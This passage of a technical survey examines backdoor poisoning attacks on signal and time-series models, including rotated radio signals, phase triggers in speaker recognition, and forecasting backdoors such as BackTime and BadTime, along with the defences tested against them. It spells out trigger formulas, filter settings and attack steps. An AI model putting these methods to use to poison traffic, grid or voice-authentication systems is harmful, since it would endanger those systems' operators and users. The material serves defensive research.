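Fine-tuning helped much more than data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the recordings. Adding noise, rescaling the signal or weakening channels mostly had little effect. Shifting the frequencies sometimes helped, for example lowering DeepCNN's ASR on the target-image data from 79.0% to 48.6% when the attacker chose recordings at random.

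Jiang, Meng and colleagues transformed each class with its own matrix so that they could reuse recordings from one task for a different task. They did not intend this step as a defence, but it worked better still as one. The attack success rate stayed below 30% even with 20% of the recordings poisoned, probably because the transformation distorted the pulse.

### Rotating a radio signal

A digital radio transmitter sends data as a series of symbols. Each symbol is a point on a plane with coordinates $I$ and $Q$, where the distance from the centre is the amplitude and the angle is the phase. The modulation scheme determines which points the transmitter may use. QPSK uses the four corners of a square, 8PSK uses eight points on a circle, and QAM16 uses a grid of 16 points.

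Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked a network that identifies the modulation scheme from 128 received points. A system could use such a classifier for security, by admitting only signals with a certain modulation. The trigger rotates every point by the same angle $\theta$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} I' \\ Q' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} I \\ Q \end{pmatrix}$$

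Not every angle can serve as a trigger. QPSK can use the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). A rotation by 90 degrees moves each point to the next, so the signal carries different data but the set of points is the same. If the data are random, the result is an ordinary QPSK signal, and the model has no trigger to learn. A rotation by 45 degrees moves (1, 1) to about (1.41, 0), where clean QPSK has no point. Only the angle left over after removing multiples of 90 degrees matters, so a rotation by 100 degrees produces the same set of points as one by 10.

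The QAM16 grid has the same symmetry. In the main experiment, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu rotated QAM16 signals, labelled them 8PSK and trained a classifier to distinguish the two schemes. Poisoning 100 signals, or 10%, gave an ASR above 90% at every noise level they tested. Clean accuracy stayed close to normal even with 400 poisoned signals.

They then tried three defences. The first rotates the training signals by random angles, so that a fixed rotation no longer stands out. At one noise level, this reduced clean accuracy from 80% to 52%, and rotating the test signals as well reduced it to 37%. Rotating a signal does not change its modulation scheme, so the classifier had probably come to rely on the usual orientation of the points. That would also explain why a rotation worked as a trigger, since it could not work if signals normally arrived at every angle.

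The other two defences look for unusual activity in the network's last hidden layer. The first, a test based on distance from the median, could not reliably separate clean from poisoned signals when the attacker had poisoned only 48 per class. The second compressed the activity to two or three dimensions and trained a classifier on the result, which was more than 98% accurate with 80 poisoned signals. However, training the classifier requires examples already labelled as clean or poisoned, which a real defender would lack. The result shows that the two groups lie far apart inside the model, so a method that needs no such labels might also separate them.

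### Two series with the same amplitudes

The third kind of phase belongs to the waves in a Fourier transform. For a series $x_0, \dots, x_3$ of four readings, the component at frequency $k$ is

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{3} x_n e^{-2\pi i k n/4}$$

The size of this complex number is the amplitude of the wave, and its angle is the phase. The series 1, 0, 0, 0 has the components 1, 1, 1, 1, and the series 0, 1, 0, 0 has the components $1$, $-i$, $-1$, $i$.

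| Frequency $k$ | Amplitude in both series | Phase in 1, 0, 0, 0 | Phase in 0, 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° | 0° |
| 1 | 1 | 0° | −90° |
| 2 | 1 | 0° | −180° |
| 3 | 1 | 0° | −270° |

The second series is the first delayed by one reading, which is a quarter of a cycle for the wave at $k = 1$ and half a cycle for the faster wave at $k = 2$. A check that uses only amplitudes cannot distinguish the two series, although a person can at a glance.

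Amplitudes can reveal a delay if they are checked over short windows. If the series 1, 0, 0, 0 is split in half, the first half contains all the energy. Delaying the series by two readings gives 0, 0, 1, 0, which moves the energy to the second half. Speech software routinely uses short windows, which can make a phase trigger harder to hide.

### Three attacks on speaker recognition

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Recognition Using Phase-Injection Hidden Trigger* (2023) presents PhaseBack, an attack on models that identify who is talking. The attacker puts the trigger in the phases of a recording, on the premise that the human ear is insensitive to phase. Changing the phases of a few frequencies alters the waveform throughout the recording.

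*GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own attack, GDBack, with PhaseBack and the later StealthPhase. PhaseBack writes the same fixed phase value into selected frequencies of every poisoned recording, which in the paper's tests were five narrow bands between about 30 and 160 Hz. StealthPhase copies a phase pattern from a reference recording into the higher frequencies, in these tests those above about 3,300 Hz. Both attacks overwrite part of the original phase with a shared pattern.

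GDBack instead adds the same phase *change* to every recording, so the resulting phases still differ from one recording to the next. It uses an all-pass filter, which delays some frequencies more than others but leaves every amplitude unchanged:

$$A = \frac{r^2 - cD + D^2}{1 - cD + r^2D^2}, \qquad c = 2r\cos\omega_c$$

Here $D$ stands for a delay of one reading and $D^2$ for a delay of two, $\omega_c$ sets the frequency with the longest delay, and $r$, which is less than 1, sets how narrowly the delay concentrates there. The top and bottom of the fraction have the same coefficients in reverse order, which is why the amplitudes do not change. The attacker applies the filter $K$ times. If $\phi_x$ is the original phase at frequency $\omega$ and $\phi_A$ is the filter's own phase, the new phase and the delay are

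$$\phi_y(\omega) = \phi_x(\omega) + K\phi_A(\omega), \qquad \tau(\omega) = -K\frac{d\phi_A(\omega)}{d\omega}$$

Xiong and colleagues set $r$ to 0.9, $K$ to 10 and the centre frequency to 4,000 Hz. By these formulas, sound at 4,000 Hz arrives about 12 milliseconds late, and the lowest frequencies only about 0.1 milliseconds late.

The experiments used two speech datasets with 251 speakers each, with 5% of the recordings poisoned. The speaker-recognition models ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector work on spectral features, while RawNet3 reads the raw waveform.

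| Data set and model | PhaseBack (ASR) | StealthPhase (ASR) | GDBack (ASR) | Clean accuracy, before and after GDBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, ECAPA-TDNN | 99.1% | 73.9% | 99.7% | 98.4%, 98.9% |
| LibriSpeech, x-vector | 96.8% | 87.7% | 98.7% | 99.6%, 99.6% |
| LibriSpeech, RawNet3 | 91.3% | 77.3% | 94.9% | 99.1%, 99.3% |
| VoxCeleb1, ECAPA-TDNN | 95.1% | 59.4% | 94.7% | 75.1%, 74.2% |
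| VoxCeleb1, x-vector | 95.8% | 62.5% | 97.8% | 76.7%, 78.3% |
| VoxCeleb1, RawNet3 | 65.3% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 80.4%, 81.4% |

GDBack was the most consistent of the three, but its lead over PhaseBack depends heavily on the last row, where PhaseBack did unusually badly. Other tests of PhaseBack on VoxCeleb1 with RawNet3 gave better results. *Evil Operation* (2023) reports an ASR of 99.1% with 10% of the recordings poisoned, and *Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.7% with 0.6% poisoned. The poisoning rate therefore cannot explain PhaseBack's 65.3%, but the number of speakers or the exact phase settings might.

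To check what activates GDBack, Xiong and colleagues separated the filter's effects on phase and amplitude. With only the phase change, the backdoored ECAPA-TDNN named the target speaker for 99.8% of recordings. With only the amplitude change, it did so for 0.3%, about the same as for clean speech. The model had also learned one particular filter, as moving the centre frequency by 500 Hz in either direction reduced the ASR from 98.7% to 1.5% or less.

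The attack can still work when the triggered audio is played aloud. The team played 200 triggered recordings per model through a phone and recorded them from a metre away. The attack success rate was 96.5% for ECAPA-TDNN, 99.0% for x-vector and 78.0% for RawNet3. The test had no clean speech recorded the same way, which would show how often playback and re-recording alone cause the models to classify speech as the target speaker's.

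### Hidden from whom?

The papers on speech call their triggers stealthy, but a trigger can be hidden from one kind of check and obvious to another.

The evidence on whether listeners would notice the triggers is indirect, because Xiong and colleagues used three programs that predict how people would rate speech quality. The ratings for GDBack were close to those for clean speech, while PhaseBack lowered one program's average rating from 4.07 to 3.78. These programs rate each recording on its own, so they cannot show whether a listener who heard both versions would notice a difference. The speech content clearly survives, since a transcription model's word error rate rose only from 6.5% to 6.7%.

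The false labels are much easier to notice than the trigger. The dataset has 251 speakers, so each has about 0.4% of the recordings on average. Relabelling 5% of all recordings as the target speaker gives that person about 13 times as many as the average speaker, and most of them contain someone else's voice. The dataset's owner could notice this by counting each speaker's recordings or playing a few of the target's. Xiong and colleagues leave a version of the attack with correct labels to future work.

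An amplitude check over the whole recording cannot detect an ideal all-pass filter, but a check over short windows might. Speech models commonly use windows of about 25 milliseconds that start 10 milliseconds apart, so a 12-millisecond delay near 4,000 Hz moves that sound by about one window. ECAPA-TDNN learned the backdoor almost perfectly, which supports this explanation because the spectral features such models use normally contain only amplitudes. The trigger must therefore leave a trace in those features, even if a person cannot see it in a plot.

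Checking signal power cannot reveal the radio trigger, because rotation does not change a point's distance from the centre. The EEG pulse is easier to detect because it repeats every 0.2 seconds, which concentrates its energy at 5 Hz and its multiples wherever the pulse starts. A defender who averages the raw recordings would miss it, because its random phase makes the pulses fall at different times and blur. Averaging the amplitude spectra instead might reveal the peaks, if they stand out from ordinary brain rhythms.

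### Defences against GDBack, and a missing detector

None of these papers tests a detector that looks for unusual phases or delays. Xiong and colleagues suggest looking for anomalies in the delay at each frequency, but only as future work. The defences they did test were more general:

| Defence, on LibriSpeech | Clean accuracy and ASR, ECAPA-TDNN | Clean accuracy and ASR, RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|
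| None | 98.9%, 99.7% | 99.3%, 94.9% |
| Remove frequencies above 3,400 Hz | 13.6%, 98.9% | 94.1%, 98.2% |
| Random changes to the phase | 98.9%, 99.7% | 99.2%, 94.9% |
| Random all-pass filter | 98.9%, 99.7% | 98.3%, 93.4% |

The ASR for ECAPA-TDNN in the second row is hard to interpret, because a model that recognises only 14% of clean recordings may be outputting the target speaker for almost every recording. RawNet3 is a better test because it still recognised most speakers. Its backdoor worked even though the defence had removed the frequencies with the longest delay. Frequencies just below the cut-off are still delayed by up to 2 milliseconds, which may be enough to trigger the backdoor.

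The random changes act directly on phase but still failed, possibly because they were too small. When Xiong and colleagues applied the trigger filter four times instead of ten, the attack success rate fell to 16.6%, but with eight applications it was still 94.4%. A random filter would therefore have to cancel much of the delay, at the right frequency. Applying the exact inverse of the trigger filter did stop the attack, but a defender would need to know which filter to reverse.

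Defences that inspect or repair the model did little better. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that pushes inputs into one class, gave the target speaker an anomaly score of 1.71, below its threshold of 2, and several non-target speakers scored about as high or higher. Fine-tuning ECAPA-TDNN on 5% of the clean training data for 50 epochs barely changed the ASR. Pruning the least active neurons lowered the ASR substantially only when clean accuracy also fell.

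A defender who suspects an all-pass filter could adapt Neural Cleanse to search over filters instead of patterns. The test would apply many filters to clean speech and check whether any makes the model identify the same person nearly every time. The ASR stayed above 94% for all the stronger filters the team tested at the right frequency, so the search could use a single strong setting and vary mainly the frequency. The steps would have to be smaller than 500 Hz. Nobody has reported such a test, and it would not detect other kinds of phase trigger.

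### Little work on other time series

Research on phase triggers comes almost entirely from speech, radio and EEG. Work on general time series has focused on waveforms that the attacker adds. Xiang and colleagues describe this work as moving from triangular waveforms to trigger generators, as does *Mind the Intention* (2026), a paper on forecasts for power networks. Nguyen and colleagues tested their forecasting defence against four attacks, including a version of FreqBack, none of which shifts the phases of the original series.

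The most similar attack outside these fields targets images. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Shift-Based Covert Backdoor Attack Strategy in Deep Neural Networks*, shift the phases of fine detail in an image's colour channels and discard any result that looks too different from the original. They report an ASR of 99% and a Neural Cleanse score of 1.73, again just below the threshold, and call for detectors for frequency-domain anomalies.

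Success with speech may not carry over to other time series. PhaseBack relies on the ear's insensitivity to phase, but people usually read other series as plots, where phase determines the shape and timing of every peak. Shifting the daily cycle in electricity demand data by a few hours would leave the amplitude spectrum almost unchanged but move the evening peak to the middle of the night, where a grid operator would probably notice it.

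## Triggers in forecasting, where the output is itself a series

In forecasting, the correct answer for each training window is the next stretch of the same series. An attacker therefore has no separate labels to change and must alter the series itself, inserting a trigger followed by the target pattern. Lin and colleagues introduced this method in BackTime, the first backdoor attack on forecasting models.

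### Writing a false future into the series

Suppose the pattern starts at time step $t$ in a set of channels $S$. Nguyen and colleagues write the two edits as

$$X[t-L_{tgr}:t,\ S] \leftarrow G_t, \qquad X[t:t+L_{ptn},\ S] \leftarrow X[t-L_{tgr}-1,\ S] \oplus P$$

Here $G_t$ is the trigger, $P$ is the pattern, and $L_{tgr}$ and $L_{ptn}$ are their lengths. $X[t-L_{tgr}-1]$ is the last reading before the trigger, and $\oplus$ adds it to every step of the pattern. (The formula that Lin and colleagues printed has the trigger in place of $P$, which appears to be a slip.)

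Suppose a road sensor's last clean reading is 200 cars. BackTime defines both the trigger and the target pattern relative to this reading. If the trigger is −10, +12, −8, +6 and the pattern is 0, 13, 27, 40, 27, 13, 0, the attacker writes 190, 212, 192, 206 and then 200, 213, 227, 240, 227, 213, 200. If the last clean reading were 500, the false peak would be 540. The model therefore has to learn a shape ("rise by 40 and fall back") instead of fixed values.

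To use the backdoor, the attacker writes only the trigger into the live data, and the model predicts the pattern. The attacker has to do this before the readings reach the forecaster, so the trigger can depend only on past data.

### One injection, 34 windows

In BackTime's main experiments, the history and the future are 12 steps each, the trigger is 4 steps and the pattern is 7. Each injection therefore changes 11 consecutive steps. A window covers 24 steps, so 24 + 11 − 1 = 34 windows contain at least one changed step.

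| First step of the window's future part | Number of windows | Altered readings in the window |
|---|---|---|
| $t-15$ to $t-13$ | 3 | Part of the trigger, in the future |
| $t-12$ to $t-4$ | 9 | The whole trigger, in the future |
| $t-3$ to $t-1$ | 3 | The trigger, split between history and future |
| $t$ to $t+6$ | 7 | The whole trigger in the history, and 7 to 1 steps of the pattern in the future |
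| $t+7$ and $t+8$ | 2 | The whole trigger and the whole pattern, in the history |
| $t+9$ to $t+18$ | 10 | What remains of the trigger and pattern, in the history |

Nine windows contain the whole trigger in their history, but only seven of these also have some of the pattern in their future. The model learns the backdoor from those seven, only one of which contains the complete pattern. In 15 other windows, at least part of the trigger is in the future, so the model also learns to predict the trigger itself.

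BackTime takes this into account by giving each window a weight when it optimises the trigger:

$$\beta = \frac{c_{ptn}}{L_{ptn}} \cdot \mathbb{1}(c_{tgr} = L_{tgr})$$

Here $c_{ptn}$ is the number of pattern steps in the window's future and $c_{tgr}$ is the number of trigger steps in its history. The second factor is 1 if the history contains the whole trigger and 0 otherwise. The seven useful windows get weights of 1, 6/7 and so on down to 1/7, which add up to 4.

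The usual poisoning rate of 3% of time steps also understates how much data is altered, because it counts only the steps at which a pattern starts. Each injection changes 11 steps, so injections that do not overlap would change about a third of the steps in the attacked channels. If the attacker uses 30% of the channels, that is about a tenth of all readings. The training part of PEMS03, a set of traffic counts from 358 sensors in California, has about 15,700 steps, which allows about 470 injections. If the attacker spread these evenly, every training window would contain an altered reading.

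### How BackTime chooses the time and the trigger

BackTime assumes that the attacker can change the training data but does not control the victim's training. The attack has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate forecaster on the clean series and measure its error at every time step. Choose the 3% of steps with the highest error.
2. Measure how similar the attacked channels are. For each channel, take the Fourier transform of the whole series, keep the 200 lowest frequencies and let a small network turn them into a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors becomes the weight of an edge between the two channels.
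3. Feed the six readings before each trigger into a graph convolutional network (GCN) that passes messages along these edges. The network outputs a trigger for every attacked channel.
4. Update the surrogate on the poisoned series, then hold it fixed and update the trigger generator. Repeat.

An experiment on PEMS03 led to the first step. Lin and colleagues sorted the time steps into ten groups by a clean model's error and attacked one group at a time with a simple zigzag trigger. The attack worked best on the group with the highest clean-model error. They compared how far the attacked and clean models' forecasts were from the target pattern, because even a failed attack would look successful if the pattern happened to resemble the real future.

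The third step uses correlations between channels because a trigger that works on one channel may also work on similar ones. The generator tended to produce ever larger triggers, which are easier for a model to learn but also easier to notice. BackTime therefore limits their size with

$$g = \Delta \cdot \tanh(\hat g)$$

where $\hat g$ is the generator's raw output. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no value of the trigger can exceed $\Delta$, which is 0.2 standard deviations of the training data. The pattern's limit is 0.4. A further loss term penalises triggers whose values do not add up to about zero. A trigger of +10, +10, +10, +10 adds up to 40, while −10, +12, −8, +6 adds up to 0 and looks more like ordinary noise.

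The fourth step approximates a two-level problem like Metattack's, because the best trigger depends on what the victim's model learns from it.

### A random trigger does most of the work

The table gives results on PEMS03 for the pattern that rises and falls back. All errors are MAEs, and a lower error against the pattern means a stronger attack. The random trigger is a fixed sequence of four random values within the same size limit. FEDformer is also the attacker's surrogate.

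| Model | Error against pattern, no attack | Random trigger | BackTime | Error on clean inputs, before and after BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 28.6 | 29.3 | 20.8 | 20.0, 21.2 |
| FEDformer | 39.9 | 15.7 | 14.1 | 15.8, 16.3 |
| Autoformer | 38.4 | 21.0 | 17.7 | 16.0, 17.1 |
| Average | 35.6 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 17.3, 18.2 |

BackTime lowers the average error against the pattern from 35.6 to 17.5. A random trigger lowers it to 22.0, which is three quarters of the improvement, without a surrogate or a trigger generator. The backdoor therefore seems to come mainly from repeatedly pairing some signal with the pattern in the training data, and the choice of signal matters less. An attacker with little expertise could do much of the same damage, and a defence that only recognised optimised triggers would miss this simpler attack.

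Most of BackTime's average advantage over the random attack comes from TimesNet, on which the random trigger had no effect. Some of the advantage may also come from the choice of time steps, because the random attack chose those at random too.

On PEMS04, another traffic data set, the random trigger beat BackTime when the attacked model had the same design as the surrogate, with an error of 16.7 compared with 25.9. Lin and colleagues write that BackTime was the strongest attack on every model on this data set, but their detailed results do not support this.

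Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a slightly different set of models and added an attack based on FreqBack that optimises a single trigger and uses it everywhere. The table gives the average error against the pattern.

| Data set | Random trigger | One optimised trigger | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 17.8 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| Weather | 15.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| ETTm1 (electricity transformer) | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

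The single optimised trigger beat BackTime on two of the three data sets, and on Weather even the random trigger beat it. Fitting the trigger to recent readings therefore does little to strengthen the attack, although it may make the trigger harder to detect.

None of these figures separates the effect of the backdoor from that of evasion. The "no attack" column in the first table comes from clean models given clean inputs, so it does not show how far the triggers alone would shift a clean model's forecast. The shift is probably small because the triggers are small, but BackTime's triggers are optimised and might shift the forecast more than random ones would.

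### TDBA: a trigger that sets the delay

BackTime's pattern starts immediately after the trigger, at the same moment in every attacked channel. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker may need delays that differ between channels. In its example, an attacker inserts a trigger at about 18:00 to make a traffic model predict congestion on a main road an hour later. The attacker also wants the model to predict congestion after half an hour on the side roads that drivers would use instead, and after two and a half hours on the roads around metro stations.

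Their attack, TDBA, gives each channel $s$ its own delay $\Delta_s$, so the pattern starts at $t + \Delta_s$. The trigger has to encode this delay. The generator therefore receives a weight for every possible delay $d$:

$$A[d, s] = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(-\frac{(d-\Delta_s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the peak and $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. A pattern of 7 steps fits into a forecast of 12 steps at delays from 0 to 5. With $\sigma = 1$, as in the experiments, a delay of 2 gives weights of about 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24, 0.05 and 0.00. Neighbouring delays get similar weights, which should make the link between delay and trigger easier to learn.

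These tests fall well short of the traffic example. The traffic data have one reading every five minutes, so the longest possible delay is 25 minutes.

A delay of five steps also raises the number of windows that one injection touches from 34 to 39. All nine windows with the whole trigger in their history now have at least four steps of the pattern in their future, and six have all seven. This gives the model more complete examples to learn from, although the pattern appears at a different place in each forecast.

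Liu and colleagues tested two trigger generators. One extends BackTime's GCN, and the other is a forecaster that runs backwards, predicting the trigger that should precede a future containing the pattern. As they describe it, the second generator receives the whole future window, including the true values around the pattern. An attacker would not have those values in a live attack, so the results may overstate how well this generator would work.

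The next table gives the forecasts' error relative to the pattern, measured only where the pattern should appear and averaged over three models. The copied trigger consists of real readings that came before a stretch resembling the pattern.

| Data set | Random trigger | Copied trigger | BackTime | TDBA, backwards forecaster | TDBA, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 23.3 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 19.7 | 17.2 |
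| PEMS04 | 32.0 | 38.5 | 30.8 | 27.4 | 27.9 |
| PEMS08 | 27.3 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Weather | 13.4 | 7.4 | 23.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| ETTh1 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

TDBA has the lowest error on every data set, and its lead on Weather is large. But the test gives each channel a random delay, which BackTime cannot encode. Liu and colleagues trained a separate BackTime attack for each delay and averaged the results. With six possible delays, each of these attacks has the right delay for about one channel in six. TSBA had a similar disadvantage in the test with random target labels, because its generator was not given the target.

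On PEMS03, TDBA beats the copied trigger by only 1.4 points, although the copied trigger contains no information about the delay. This suggests that a model can get fairly close to the pattern without being given its exact start time. The comparison also lacks a clean model, so it is hard to tell how much of each result is due to an attack.

Liu and colleagues also removed the delay weights from the GCN version and attacked Autoformer. The error rose from 16.9 to 30.6, which they take as evidence that the weights matter. But BackTime has no information about the delays either, and its error on the same model and data set was 18.3. Dropping the weights therefore seems to have removed more than timing information from TDBA. A more direct test would be to insert a trigger made for one delay and check whether the pattern appears at that delay and not at another.

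### BadTime: long forecasts and control of training

BackTime and TDBA attack forecasts of 12 steps. BadTime, by Xiang and colleagues, attacks forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, but it needs a more powerful attacker, one who runs the outside service that trains the victim's model. The victim sends this service their data and model design, and the attacker can change the data and the training procedure but not the architecture.

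Long forecasts are difficult to attack partly because the false pattern makes up so few of the values the model learns to predict. In a typical test, the pattern covers the first 52 steps of a 96-step forecast in one of seven channels, which is 52 of 672 predicted values, or 7.7% of a poisoned window. With 10% of the windows poisoned, the pattern makes up less than 0.8% of all predicted values in the training data. With 321 channels, it makes up less than 0.02%.

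BadTime compensates by splitting the training loss into three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_1 \mathcal{L}_{clean} + \alpha_2 \mathcal{L}_{target} + \alpha_3 \mathcal{L}_{other}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{clean}$ measures the error on clean windows. $\mathcal{L}_{target}$ measures the error against the poisoned future in the target channels of poisoned windows, and $\mathcal{L}_{other}$ measures ordinary forecasting error in the other channels of those windows. By raising $\alpha_2$, the attacker can make the model learn the pattern however rare it is, which an attacker who only poisons data cannot do.

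BadTime also spreads the trigger over several channels, which need not be the ones whose forecasts it changes. For each trigger channel, it finds the delay at which the channel's readings correlate best with later readings in the target channel, and uses that delay to place that part of the trigger. Temperature, for example, may affect electricity demand several hours later. BadTime initialises the trigger with real readings that preceded a stretch similar to the pattern, then optimises it together with the model.

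BadTime poisons a mix of windows whose true future resembles the pattern and windows whose true future is most unlike it. If all the poisoned windows were of one kind, the model could link the pattern to another feature they share instead of to the trigger.

Across seven data sets and six models, the average error in the target channel was 0.725 without an attack, 0.673 with BackTime and 0.288 with BadTime. These figures are on a different scale from the earlier ones. BadTime raised the average error on clean inputs by only 0.7%. For 720-hour forecasts on an electricity data set, the pattern was 396 steps long and the error was 0.960 without an attack, 0.857 with BackTime and 0.505 with BadTime.

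Xiang and colleagues also tested which parts of the attack matter, using 96-step forecasts on the same data set.

| Version of the attack | Error in the target channel |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.781 |
| BackTime | 0.750 |
| BadTime | 0.312 |
| BadTime with the trigger at the end of the history | 0.445 |
| BadTime with a fixed random trigger | 0.525 |
| BadTime with the standard training loss | 0.561 |
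| BadTime with randomly chosen trigger channels | 0.589 |

A random trigger used with BadTime's training procedure did far better than BackTime's optimised trigger. Much of the gap between the two attacks therefore probably comes from control over training, which BackTime's attacker does not have. The comparison still shows that BackTime has little effect on long forecasts.

The choice of channels had the largest effect, but the reason is uncertain. BadTime scores channels with a small graph attention network, and the published procedure has no step that trains this network, so it is unclear why its scores should measure influence. Xiang and colleagues note that the chosen channels usually include the target channel. A random choice of two channels out of seven misses the target channel 71% of the time, which might explain most of the difference. A trigger in one channel did almost as well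 as a trigger in two, with an error of 0.363 compared with 0.336 in the main experiment.

### When is a forecast wrong enough?

A classifier either gives a triggered input the target label or does not, but a forecast can fall anywhere between the true future and the attacker's pattern. An error of 17.5 is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

On PEMS03, the models attacked with BackTime had an average error of 17.5 against the attacker's pattern, close to their ordinary error of 18.2 against real traffic. The pattern has a simple, fixed shape and should be easier to predict than traffic, so similar errors don't show that the attack fully succeeded.

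It also matters how far a clean model would be from the pattern. In the earlier example, a forecast that stayed at the last clean reading of 200 cars would have an average error of only 17.1 against the pattern, because the size limit keeps the pattern close to that reading. Xiang and colleagues take the clean model into account when they measure how much of a backdoor a defence removes:

$$\text{Removal rate} = \frac{E_{defended} - E_{backdoored}}{E_{clean} - E_{backdoored}}$$

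Each $E$ is a model's error against the poisoned future. If this error is 0.34 for the backdoored model and 0.78 for a clean one, a defence that raises it to 0.56 has removed half of the backdoor. A defence only needs to push the forecast as far from the pattern as a clean model's forecast would be.

Nguyen and colleagues also measure the error on clean inputs, to distinguish a successful attack from a model that forecasts badly in general. This check does not detect a model that goes wrong only when the trigger is present. If such a model's forecast is far from both the target pattern and the true values, the attack counts as a failure, even though the forecast could still do harm.

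An average error also does not capture the shape of the forecast. The example pattern was 200, 213, 227, 240, 227, 213, 200. A forecast with the same peak one step late (200, 200, 213, 227, 240, 227, 213) has an average error of 11.4. A flat forecast of 213 cars at every step has an error of 11.6. The scores are almost the same, but only the first forecast predicts the congestion the attacker wanted.

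Averaging over many windows causes a similar problem, because the same score could come from a trigger that works perfectly half the time or from one that always moves the forecast halfway to the pattern. To separate these cases, a paper could report the share of triggered windows in which the forecast is closer to the pattern than to a clean model's forecast. This measure would resemble an attack success rate.

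A forecast may closely match the attacker's pattern without achieving what the attacker wants. If a traffic system changes its lights only when the forecast exceeds 235 cars, a predicted peak of 234 won't trigger the change, though 236 would. *Mind the Intention* criticises BackTime and BadTime for optimising only the forecasting error, and designs attacks around the decisions that power-grid operators base on forecasts.

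## Finding triggers in time series

BackTime keeps its triggers small, and Lin and colleagues used two anomaly detectors to test whether this hides them. GDN predicts each channel from related channels and flags large errors. USAD flags readings that its autoencoders reconstruct poorly. The team trained both detectors on each data set's clean test split, then ran them on the poisoned training split to find the altered time steps. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

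| Detector | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS08 | Weather | ETTm1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.545 | 0.527 | 0.533 | 0.645 | 0.537 |
| USAD | 0.515 | 0.518 | 0.498 | 0.539 | 0.528 |

Apart from GDN on Weather, the detectors did little better than guessing. GDN's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.5 on the other four data sets. If the attack alters a third of the time steps, a detector that flags every step also scores 0.5.

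Evading two detectors, GDN and USAD, is not enough to call an attack stealthy. Lin and colleagues did not test the detectors on a cruder trigger, so they might miss any change of this size. Both also flag readings that seem out of place, whereas a backdoor has to repeat the same pairing of trigger and target hundreds of times. A detector that checks for this repetition might find the attack.

### Borrowing defences from classification

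Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 classifier defences to forecasting and tested them on the PEMS03, Weather and ETTm1 datasets with the forecasting models SimpleTM, FEDformer and TimesNet. Ten of the defences act before, during or after training, and three check inputs at test time. Some defences compare samples within a class, so the team sorted windows into clusters and treated each cluster as a class. They left out defences that must try every possible label, because a forecaster has no labels.

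A good defence raises the error against the attacker's pattern on triggered inputs (the triggered error) without raising the error on clean inputs. But a defence can also raise the triggered error by making the model worse at everything, which Nguyen and colleagues call a false win. For example, they fine-tuned TimesNet after a BackTime attack on PEMS03. The triggered error rose from 22.7 to 23.5, but the clean error rose from 19.5 to 23.0. To penalise such cases, they combine both errors in a Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating:

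$$\text{FDER} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{P_0}{P}\right) - \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{C_0}{C}\right)\right)$$

Here $P_0$ and $P$ are the triggered errors before and after the defence, and $C_0$ and $C$ are the clean errors. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. In the TimesNet example, the gain is 1 − 22.7/23.5 = 0.03 and the loss is 1 − 19.5/23.0 = 0.15, so the FDER is 0.44, which is worse than using no defence.

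The rating ignores any fall in the triggered error, even though a fall means the backdoor has become stronger. On Weather, a defence called ESTI lowered FEDformer's triggered error under BackTime from 8.0 to 4.9, but the FDER was still 0.5.

The next table gives the results of the ten training-phase defences on PEMS03, averaged over the three models.

| Defence | Method | Triggered error, random trigger | Triggered error, BackTime | Clean error, BackTime | FDER, BackTime |
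|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8 | 14.2 | 17.6 | – |
| Spectral | Removes windows with outlying internal representations | 18.4 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 0.54 |
| TED | Removes windows whose neighbours change oddly from layer to layer | 20.1 | 14.0 | 18.6 | 0.50 |
| TED++ | Refines TED | 19.2 | 14.5 | 18.6 | 0.51 |
| IMS | Searches for trigger-like changes and masks the parts of the model that respond | 17.7 | 14.4 | 18.4 | 0.51 |
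| ABL | Unlearns the windows that the model learns fastest | 19.1 | 14.5 | 18.8 | 0.51 |
| ESTI | Splits windows by loss and isolates the suspects | 17.2 | 15.9 | 19.2 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on clean data | 30.9 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 0.59 |
| NAD | Adds distillation to fine-tuning | 26.8 | 18.2 | 18.6 | 0.60 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes inactive neurons, then fine-tunes | 31.6 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 0.62 |
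| PDB | Trains in a second backdoor, controlled by the owner, to override the first | 54.7 | 22.4 | 19.0 | 0.64 |

Filtering, trigger reconstruction and loss-based methods hardly changed the triggered error under BackTime. Fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and PDB helped somewhat, but all four need data that the owner knows to be clean (5% of the training windows for fine-tuning). PDB was also tested with the trigger's length, which a real defender would not know, and it does much worse without it.

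The three test-time defences were poor detectors. The best, TeCo, corrupts an input in several ways and checks whether the forecasts react consistently. Its average AUC was 0.55. Nguyen and colleagues also consider these defences too slow for live forecasting. The slowest, STRIP, raised the time for 200 forecasts on PEMS03 from 2.5 to 278 seconds. But that is only 1.4 seconds per forecast, and the traffic sensors deliver one reading every five minutes, so poor accuracy is the bigger obstacle on that dataset.

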